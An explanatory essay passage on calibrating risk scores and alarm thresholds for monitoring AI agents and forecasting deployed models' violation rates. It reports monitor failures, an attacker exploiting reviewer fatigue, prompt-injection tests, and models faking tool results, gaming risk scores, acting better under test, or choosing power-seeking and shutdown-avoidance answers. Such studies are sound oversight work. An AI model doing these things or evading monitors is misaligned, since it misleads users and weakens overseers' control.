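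The threshold is the cost of a review divided by the loss it prevents. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the equivalent rule for medicine: if treating a sick patient gains $P$ and treating a healthy one loses $L$, treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk of being sick is above $L/(L+P)$. In our example, a useful review gains 995 dollars and a needless one loses 5, which again gives 0.5%.

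For the four-value score, this means reviewing the 1,000 sessions that scored 1% or 5%, which contain 13 of the 20 violations.

| Sessions reviewed | Number | Violations caught | Loss prevented | Cost of reviews | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of 5% | 200 | 8 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 1% or more | 1,000 | 13 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.2% or more | 3,000 | 17 | 17,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 |
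| All | 10,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 50,000 | −30,000 |

The best of these options lets seven violations through. Catching them would take another 9,000 reviews, which would cost $45,000 and prevent a loss of $7,000.

Calibration matters most near the threshold. Raising the top score from 5% to 50% would increase the expected calibration error by 0.009, but the operator would review the same sessions. Raising the 0.2% score to 0.6% would increase the error by only 0.0008, but the operator would review 2,000 more sessions and the net benefit would fall from $8,000 to $2,000.

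Larger errors can make the score useless or harmful without changing its AUROC. If all four values were 15 times higher, the operator would review everything and lose $30,000, and if they were 15 times lower, the operator would review nothing. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. A patient with a 40% risk would then be told it was 4% and decide against a biopsy.

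Some agents decide for themselves whether to act or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that these agents should act only if their probability of being right is at least one minus the ratio of the two costs, which is 99.5% here. It also proves that a constant bias in that probability raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. An agent that overstates its confidence by half a percentage point would keep acting until the real risk reached 1%, twice the correct threshold.

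### Reviewers who miss violations

Reviewers don't catch everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this by adding the probability of an error after review to the threshold. For policy violations, it is more natural to assume that reviewers miss a fixed share, because they can only miss violations that occurred. If reviewers catch 80%, each review prevents only $800p$ dollars of loss on average, and the threshold rises to 0.625%. We found exactly this violation rate among the sessions that scored 1%, so reviewing them would only break even.

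Reviewers may also get worse as they review more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer of a coding agent's actions who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but whose reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best setting, which sent 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

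Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, so only the general pattern is informative. The pattern still matters for our example, because reviewing the sessions that scored 1% gains only 1,000 dollars. If the extra 800 reviews make the reviewers miss one of the eight violations in the top group, they lose that gain.

Before adding fatigue, Turan also looked for the threshold with the lowest total penalty on 125 hand-labelled actions, and found that it meant escalating almost everything. This result depends heavily on the data. Allowing an action that should have been blocked carried 50 times the penalty of escalating a safe one, so escalating everything is better than allowing everything if more than 2% of actions should be blocked. In this data, about 25% should have been. If only 0.2% of actions were dangerous, escalating everything would carry ten times the penalty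 of allowing everything.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that an operator with time for only a fixed number of reviews should choose the sessions with the largest expected savings. The operator should skip any session where a review would cost more than it saves. If all violations cost the same, the sessions to review are those with the highest scores, but if costs differ, the order can change. After subtracting 5 dollars for the review, the expected saving is 35 dollars for a session with a 0.2% risk and 20,000 dollars at stake, but only 5 dollars for one with a 1% risk and 1,000 dollars at stake. The score then needs to get the ratio between the two risks right as well as their order.

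### Decision curves

Different operators have different costs, so a developer may want to know how useful a score is over a range of thresholds. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, calculates the net benefit at each threshold $t$:

$$NB(t) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

$TP$ is the number of violating sessions with a score of at least $t$, $FP$ is the number of clean sessions with a score of at least $t$, and $n$ is the number of all sessions. The factor $t/(1-t)$ is the weight of one false alarm relative to one caught violation. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9. Vickers and colleagues explain that a doctor who uses this threshold considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a threshold of 0.5% implies that a missed violation is 199 times as bad as a needless review. At that threshold, our score has a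 net benefit of 13 − 987/199, or 8.04 violations per 10,000 sessions, which is equivalent to catching about eight violations with no false alarms.

A decision curve plots this number against the threshold, together with the curves for reviewing everything and nothing. These are some points for our example, in violations per 10,000 sessions:

| Threshold | Four-value score | Review everything | Review nothing |
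|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.0 | −30.2 | 0 |
| 2% | 4.1 | −183.7 | 0 |
| 4.5% | −1.0 | −450.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | −1,088.9 | 0 |

The curve contains the same information as the Murphy diagram, on a different scale. It also shows the same weakness between 4% and 5%.

Vickers and colleagues advise first choosing a reasonable range of thresholds, based on the harm each kind of mistake causes, and then checking whether the score beats both defaults over that range. We should not choose the threshold from the curve. Our score has its highest net benefit at the lowest thresholds only because false alarms count for less there.

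*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that this check needs only two violation rates. Using the score is better than reviewing nothing exactly when the violation rate among the sessions it selects is above the threshold, and better than reviewing everything exactly when the rate among the other sessions is below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5%, our score meets both conditions, with a rate of 13/1,000 = 1.3% among the selected sessions and 7/9,000 = 0.08% among the others. An analyst can report these two rates even when there are too few violations to draw a reliability diagram.

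The two conditions also show which errors are dangerous. A score that is too high adds safe sessions to the selected group and may push the group's violation rate below the threshold. According to Hoessly, this is more likely when the threshold is above the base rate, as it is here. A score that is too low is more dangerous when the threshold is below the base rate. If a violation cost 5,000 dollars, for example, the threshold would be 0.1%, and reviewing everything would have a net benefit of 50,000 dollars. A score 15 times too low would select only the top 200 sessions, for a net benefit of 39,000 dollars, so the operator would be better off reviewing everything.

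Net benefit is uncertain when violations are few. In our example, reviewing the sessions that scored 1% gains 1,000 dollars, but this estimate rests on five violations and has a standard error of about 2,200 dollars. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) argues against demanding statistical significance in such cases. It describes a hypothetical model that would spare 9 in 100 patients a biopsy at a threshold of 10%. In a test on 600 patients, the model's advantage over biopsying everyone wasn't quite significant (p = 0.058). At a threshold of 5%, even a test on 250,000 patients would have little statistical power.

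They advise choosing the option with the highest estimated net benefit and treating the uncertainty as a possible reason to collect more data. For now, then, our operator should review the sessions that scored 1%. These reviews will also produce the labels needed to check whether reviewing is worthwhile.

### Limiting false alarms

Operators who can't quantify the harm of a violation often set a limit on false alarms instead. They then use the scores of clean sessions to choose the threshold. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm only if a new session scores higher than all $m$ clean sessions set aside for this purpose.

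To see how many clean sessions this takes for a limit of 5%, imagine the score that exactly 5% of all clean sessions exceed. Our threshold is too low only if all $m$ sessions happened to fall at or below that score, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. This first drops below 5% at $m = 59$. For a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ and an error probability $\delta$, Gao gives the minimum as

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

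With more clean sessions, the operator can use a lower threshold. If no scores tie, the share of clean sessions that score above the $r$-th highest of $m$ clean scores has a Beta$(r, m-r+1)$ distribution. With 100 clean sessions, the operator can therefore set the threshold at the second-highest score to keep this share below 5% with 95% confidence, or at the fifth-highest to keep it below 10%.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also offers a weaker guarantee, which controls the error rate only on average over possible calibration samples. For our simple rule, 19 clean sessions are enough to keep the average false-alarm rate at 5%. But any particular set of 19 has a 38% chance of producing a false-alarm rate above 5%, so an operator who will set the threshold only once should prefer the stronger guarantee.

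Clean sessions are plentiful when violations are rare, so even strict false-alarm limits are practical. A 1% limit takes 299 clean sessions and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. But we can't use clean sessions to estimate how many violations the alarm will catch. Our score caught 13 of 20 violations at the 0.5% threshold, a detection rate of 65% with an exact 95% interval of 41% to 85%.

### A monitor with a high AUROC that caught nothing

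Gao tested alarm thresholds for monitors that read a model's internal activations. In the main experiment, an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result from the AgentDojo benchmark that contained planted instructions. The monitor then predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The agent attempted each case ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt in a case set off the monitor, and a detection if any unsafe attempt did.

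One monitor averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. At the 10% threshold, it detected four.

The AUROC doesn't show this because it compares attempts across all scores, while an alarm's ability to catch unsafe attempts depends on whether they score higher than almost all safe ones. The threshold also has to be higher when each case has ten attempts, because any of them can cause a false alarm. A monitor that used only visible information, such as text and tools, caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting with one attempt per case, but only 2 of 38 with ten attempts.

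Three other monitors raised too many false alarms at the 10% setting. They caught 20 to 22 of the 38 unsafe cases, but raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of the 75 cases with a safe attempt. If the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the monitor with the 18.7% rate would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising so many. The distributions probably differed, in which case the 95% guarantee didn't apply to the test. False alarm rates also varied by app. At the 5% setting, the visible-information monitor had a rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% for tasks in the messaging app Slack.

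The test had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so the evidence is insufficient by the paper's own rule. Two more cases wouldn't have changed the main result much, because the monitor detected none of the 38, which already puts the upper 95% limit for its detection rate at about 9%. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used one small model and one kind of attack, and almost half of the cases contained an unsafe attempt. Gao also didn't measure the cost of reviews or blocked actions, so we can't calculate the monitor's net benefit in dollars.

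Activation monitors did better in two of Gao's other tests. Combined with visible information, they caught 64% of high-stakes requests and 72% of upcoming refusals while staying under the 5% limit on false alarms. In a fourth test, on web tasks, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent clean units for calibration. Even a 10% limit needs 29, so Gao set no threshold and didn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

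### Limiting violations among allowed sessions

An operator may care more about the violations that get through than about false alarms. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) sets a limit on the violation rate among allowed inputs. An operator can keep measuring this rate after the system goes live, because allowed sessions, unlike blocked ones, run to the end.

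Write $S$ for the score, $m(S)$ for the true violation rate at that score, and $\tau$ for the threshold below which the system allows an input. The violation rate among allowed inputs is then

$$R(\tau) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[S \mid S<\tau]}_{\text{average score}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m(S)-S \mid S<\tau]}_{\text{average calibration error}}$$

Both averages cover only the allowed inputs. With a threshold of 0.5%, we allow 9,000 sessions, and their average score is 0.083%. Their violation rate was 0.078%, so the average error is −0.005 percentage points. Errors above the threshold don't affect this rate, and errors below it can cancel out.

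If the score is perfectly calibrated, the violation rate among allowed sessions can't exceed the threshold, but it may be far lower. A limit on the average rate can also lead to a different decision than comparing costs. Suppose the operator accepts a rate of 0.15%. Allowing all but the top 200 sessions meets this limit, with 12 violations in 9,800 sessions, or 0.12%. But the operator would then skip reviewing the 800 sessions that scored 1%, even though those reviews are worth their cost.

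### Learn Then Test

The procedure that Messoudi and Mansar recommend, Learn Then Test, doesn't assume that the score is calibrated. It works as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, list the possible thresholds in order, starting with those that allow the fewest inputs.
2. At the first threshold, count the allowed inputs in the calibration data and the violations among them.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing that few violations, or fewer, if the true violation rate were exactly at the limit $\alpha$.
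4. If this probability is at most $\delta$, certify the threshold and move on to the next one. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the last certified threshold. If there is none, block or review everything.

Testing many thresholds usually raises the chance of a mistake, but the fixed order prevents this. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails its test, so it can certify a threshold whose true violation rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes. The probability of that is at most $\delta$. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves that the guarantee holds for any order fixed in advance, although a poor order makes the procedure stop too early.

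Messoudi and Mansar compared it with two simpler rules. One uses the limit itself as the threshold, which is safe only if the score is calibrated. The other picks the threshold that blocks the fewest harmless inputs while keeping the observed violation rate in the calibration data within the limit. The scores came from small decision models that return a number instead of text and from some specialised classifiers. The tasks included content moderation, prompt injection, recorded agent runs and document search. They made 282 comparisons, testing 47 combinations of model and dataset at six limits from 5% to 50%.

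| Rule | Thresholds with a measurable rate | Above the limit on test data | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit used as threshold | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Observed rate within the limit | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn Then Test, $\delta$ = 10% | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

The second rule exceeds the limit about half the time because it picks a threshold whose observed rate is only just acceptable, leaving no margin for chance. Learn Then Test adds that margin, but it certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 comparisons, which were probably the harder ones. Leaving these out makes its 7.8% rate of exceeding the limit look somewhat better than it would if all the rules were judged on the same comparisons. Even as a share of all 282 comparisons, however, Learn Then Test exceeded the limit in 4%, compared with 37% for the first rule and 38% for the second.

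A low calibration error didn't guarantee a usable threshold. On a set of programming questions, fine-tuning raised one model's calibration error from 0.051 to 0.160, but also raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.81. With a limit of 15%, Learn Then Test certified a threshold only for the fine-tuned version.

### When violations are rare

In the test data that Messoudi and Mansar used, 44% to 67% of the inputs were positive. Their strictest limit of 5% would have no effect at our base rate of 0.2%, because an operator could allow every session and still be far below it. A useful limit has to be lower than the base rate, for example 0.1%.

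Certifying such a limit takes far more data. With no violations among $N$ allowed sessions, the probability in step 3 is $(1-\alpha)^N$, so the minimum has the same form as the one for false alarms. For a limit of 0.1% and 90% confidence, it is

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}301.4$$

The operator therefore needs at least 2,302 labelled sessions that the score would allow, with no violations among them. For a 5% limit, 45 would be enough. The minimum rises to about 3,900 if the sessions contain one violation, and to about 6,700 if they contain three. Planning for only the minimum is risky, because even if the true rate were 0.043%, as in our lowest group, there would be only a 37% chance of finding no violations in 2,302 sessions.

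In our example, allowing only the sessions that scored 0.05% gives 3 violations in 7,000. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of 3 or fewer violations would be 8.2%, so this threshold passes at 90% confidence but fails at 95%. Adding the sessions that scored 0.2% gives 7 violations in 9,000. The observed rate is still below 0.1%, but the probability of 7 or fewer violations at a true rate of 0.1% is 32%, so this threshold fails at 90% confidence and the procedure stops.

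Under the certified rule, the operator reviews 3,000 sessions and has a net benefit of 2,000 dollars, compared with 8,000 dollars under the cost-based threshold. The extra caution may be worth the lost 6,000 dollars if the operator has promised someone a violation rate below 0.1%, or if some violations could cost far more than 1,000 dollars.

The certificate also depends on accurate labels and independent sessions. A grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of clean sessions would add about 35 false violations to the 7,000 sessions in the lowest group, and the procedure would not certify any threshold. If many sessions are runs of the same task, the binomial calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, and the operator may certify a threshold that isn't safe.

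## Checking forecast violation rates against production

A risk score gives the probability of a violation in one session. Before releasing a new model, a developer also wants to forecast how often the model will break each rule once people are using it. The developer can test this forecast against the rate measured after release, which gives one result per rule instead of one per session. If the developer forecasts 10 violations per 100,000 replies and 30 occur, the forecast was a third of the actual rate.

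OpenAI has tested forecasts like this on its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
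4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers made the forecast for GPT-5.4, for example, by having it continue conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2. The simulated conversations look like ordinary use, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

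The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, it covers 20 categories. Eleven concern content such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. Their rates in production ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Our invented agent's base rate of 0.2%, or 200 per 100,000, would be near the top of that range.

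Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides grader errors. If a grader misses half the violations in both sets, the forecast looks right even though the real rate is twice as high as forecast. For the misalignment categories, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, which may be less informative in future models. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

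### Scoring the forecasts

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, the researchers registered three hypotheses. The first was that simulation would beat a "no change" forecast, which repeats the old model's rates. The second was that it would beat a forecast based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

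The failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts isn't a forecast for ordinary use, so the researchers used data from three earlier models to convert GPT-5.4's test results into production rates. For each of the nine categories where they could do this, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the earlier models' test failure rates to the logarithm of their production rates.

Williams and colleagues care most about ratios, because a forecast that is ten times too low is a serious error whether the true rate is 1 or 100 per 100,000. But a ratio doesn't show how much data it is based on, so for the hypothesis tests they used the binomial log-likelihood, which is the log score applied to counts.

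They did use ratios to describe the size of the errors, and a ratio is infinite or undefined if one of the counts is zero. Jeffreys smoothing avoids this by adding half a violation and half a clean reply to the counts, as the Jeffreys interval does. With no flags in 200,000 replies, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000.

Log-likelihood gives common behaviours much more weight than the ratio between forecast and observed rates does. The simulation forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, and 322 occurred, about 2.5 times as many. For "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, it forecast 1.7 cases and 35.2 occurred, about 21 times as many. Compared with a perfect forecast, the error on fabricated facts still adds more to the total log penalty per 100,000 replies, about 105 compared to about 73 for calculator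 hacking.

### Better than hard prompts, but not better than "no change"

The p-values come from a sign-flip test like the one for misleading precedents, except that it is one-sided and uses categories instead of queues. They changed twice during the study.

| Version of the forecasts | Against Challenging Prompts | Against "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before the release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
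| 20 April, with an improved simulator | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.047 | 0.66 |

Williams and colleagues made the April forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They therefore warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmatory. The forecasts they made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

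A few categories determine these results. Correcting the one copied number turns the average comparison with "no change" from slightly in favour of simulation to slightly against it. If we leave out the fabricated facts category altogether, the average favours simulation again. About three quarters of simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts comes from sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 gave almost no unsafe replies to the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

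Across 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, largely because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. From the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, we can calculate a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a "no change" forecast. The median error for both is about a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the same median for the simulation across all the releases.

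Simulation has a clearer advantage in predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, which "no change" can't do. Among the categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, there were 13 cases in which the production rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The researchers compared the simulated rates of the new and old models, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, simulation correctly predicted a rise in harassment, from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, but the predicted level was far too low because the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4.

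Results for categories that changed a lot need careful interpretation, because nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. For GPT-5.4, simulation had a smaller error than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 others. Some split like this is inevitable, because "no change" does badly where a rate has changed and well where it hasn't. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, and the remedy is again to select categories by their forecasts. The simulated rate clearly differed from the old production rate by at least 1.5 times in eight categories, and simulation was closer to the outcome in four of them and "no change" in the other four. A developer who sees a large predicted change should therefore be cautious about acting on it, although eight categories from one release are not much evidence.

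The simulation also tended to make GPT-5.4 look safer than it was. Its forecasts were too low in eight of the eleven content categories.

The third hypothesis held up, since the audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new kind of misalignment. At a rate of 0.003%, a new behaviour would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and the chance of fewer than ten cases is about 0.5%. But the audit's result shows that no new behaviour was this common only if the automatic audit notices any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, which the researchers assumed. Their evidence is that the audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but this is a single, fairly common behaviour and the test was retrospective.

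### Unrealistic simulation or changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation was unrealistic or because people used the new model differently from the old one. To separate these, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own traffic. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it continues its own. Then

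$$\frac{\text{production rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{production rate}}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{unrealistic simulation}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4\to 5.2)}}_{\text{changed traffic}}$$

The first factor compares the same model on the same traffic, so only the simulation can explain a difference. The second keeps the model and simulation the same and changes only the conversations. The two factors can partly cancel each other out.

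The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from that used in production, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a file may give different results when the simulation runs later.

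Developers can check for this kind of error before a release by simulating the old model on its own traffic. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast up by the same ratio would have changed it from 36.5 to 54.4, closer to the actual 63.4. But doing this for all nine categories with published figures would have reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

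Traffic changes even while the same model is in use. In a typical category, the violation rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between models, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that it may be better to use only the most recent conversations. OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.5, with recent GPT-5.4 conversations, and warned that the results reflect one point in time.

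### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. The researchers graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the violation rates with those in production.

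They found that 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 11) of the production rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would be compatible with a production rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The correlation was 0.65. In the main paper, which used three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Forecasts based on WildChat also identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

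Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

The forecasts were worst for the six categories closest to agent work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six of these. An error factor can't be below 1, so the six can average at most about 4.5 on that measure. The figure of 37 is for "raw" errors, so perhaps it was calculated without the smoothing and is dominated by a few rates near zero. Errors measured by log-likelihood were also significantly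 larger in these six categories, so the difference seems real even if its size is unclear.

WildChat's poor performance here is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and few resemble agent work.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

Both studies measure how often a single ChatGPT reply breaks a rule. Even the data for the six agent-related categories come from chat, and the production data exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An operator can't use a per-reply rate to predict how many long agent sessions will contain a violation, for the same reasons that compounding was unreliable earlier.

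Agent sessions are also much harder to replay. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, limited to those for which they had the complete state of the code.

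The simulator had four resources: a record of the original session, which let it give the same response to the same call; a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands; past responses to similar calls; and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, another model was given the real ending of a session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

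We can learn little about rare violations from this result. If 0.2% of the simulated sessions contained a violation, and the judge always recognized those as fake but guessed on the rest, its rate of picking the simulated ending as real would only fall from 50% to 49.9%.

A more relevant check is whether the simulated violation rates match those in production. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, the rates were similar to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words. But this is the easiest case for the simulator, because a new model may act differently from the old one, and the original session then gives the simulator less information. The forecast rates for GPT-5.5 were higher than GPT-5.4's in most categories, but the researchers don't report the rates after its release. No published test seems to compare forecast violation rates for tool-using agents with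 the rates after release.

### Extrapolating to behaviour that hasn't happened yet

Replaying conversations works only for behaviour that is common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Checking only one reply per query can miss much of the risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most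 likely reply, but 74% at least once in 10,000 random tries. The researchers also estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting the results.

To forecast the worst query among $n$ future ones, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that the share of queries $S(\psi)$ scoring above $\psi$ often falls exponentially once $\psi$ is high. Its logarithm is then a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, with a negative slope $a$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is

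$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| Share of queries | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
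| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no failures could still expect a few queries in a large deployment to fail fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested this with generated questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. With 1,000 questions, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of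 magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

The errors were much smaller in a test closer to agent behaviour. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer over many more. When no prompt in the sample raised that probability above 50%, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But choosing an answer about an action isn't the same as taking the action, and the researchers note that the model may behave differently on open-ended tasks.

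All these forecasts assume that test queries and future queries come from the same source. That was true in the experiments because the "deployment" was a larger batch of generated queries. But real users may ask for new things, and attackers change their methods once they see what works.

### When the line bends

The method can fail even when both sets come from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

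The paper traces the errors to three causes. First, chance affects the forecast because the line is fitted to only a few extreme scores. Second, the true curve may not be straight, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Third, the small sample may miss a rare kind of query, which makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the queries. A sample of 44 queries has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 queries has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, so no line fitted to those scores can show what the attack prompts would do.

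Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its highest scores follow a line. This reduced the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a chat model has to keep a password secret. They also applied the method to an agent, which they believe nobody had done before. The agent was a small neural network that moves through a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps, and training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. Each task is a map whose exact risk the researchers can calculate, which isn't possible for an agent that reads email or edits code. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They found no sign of this in a separate check of longer replies.
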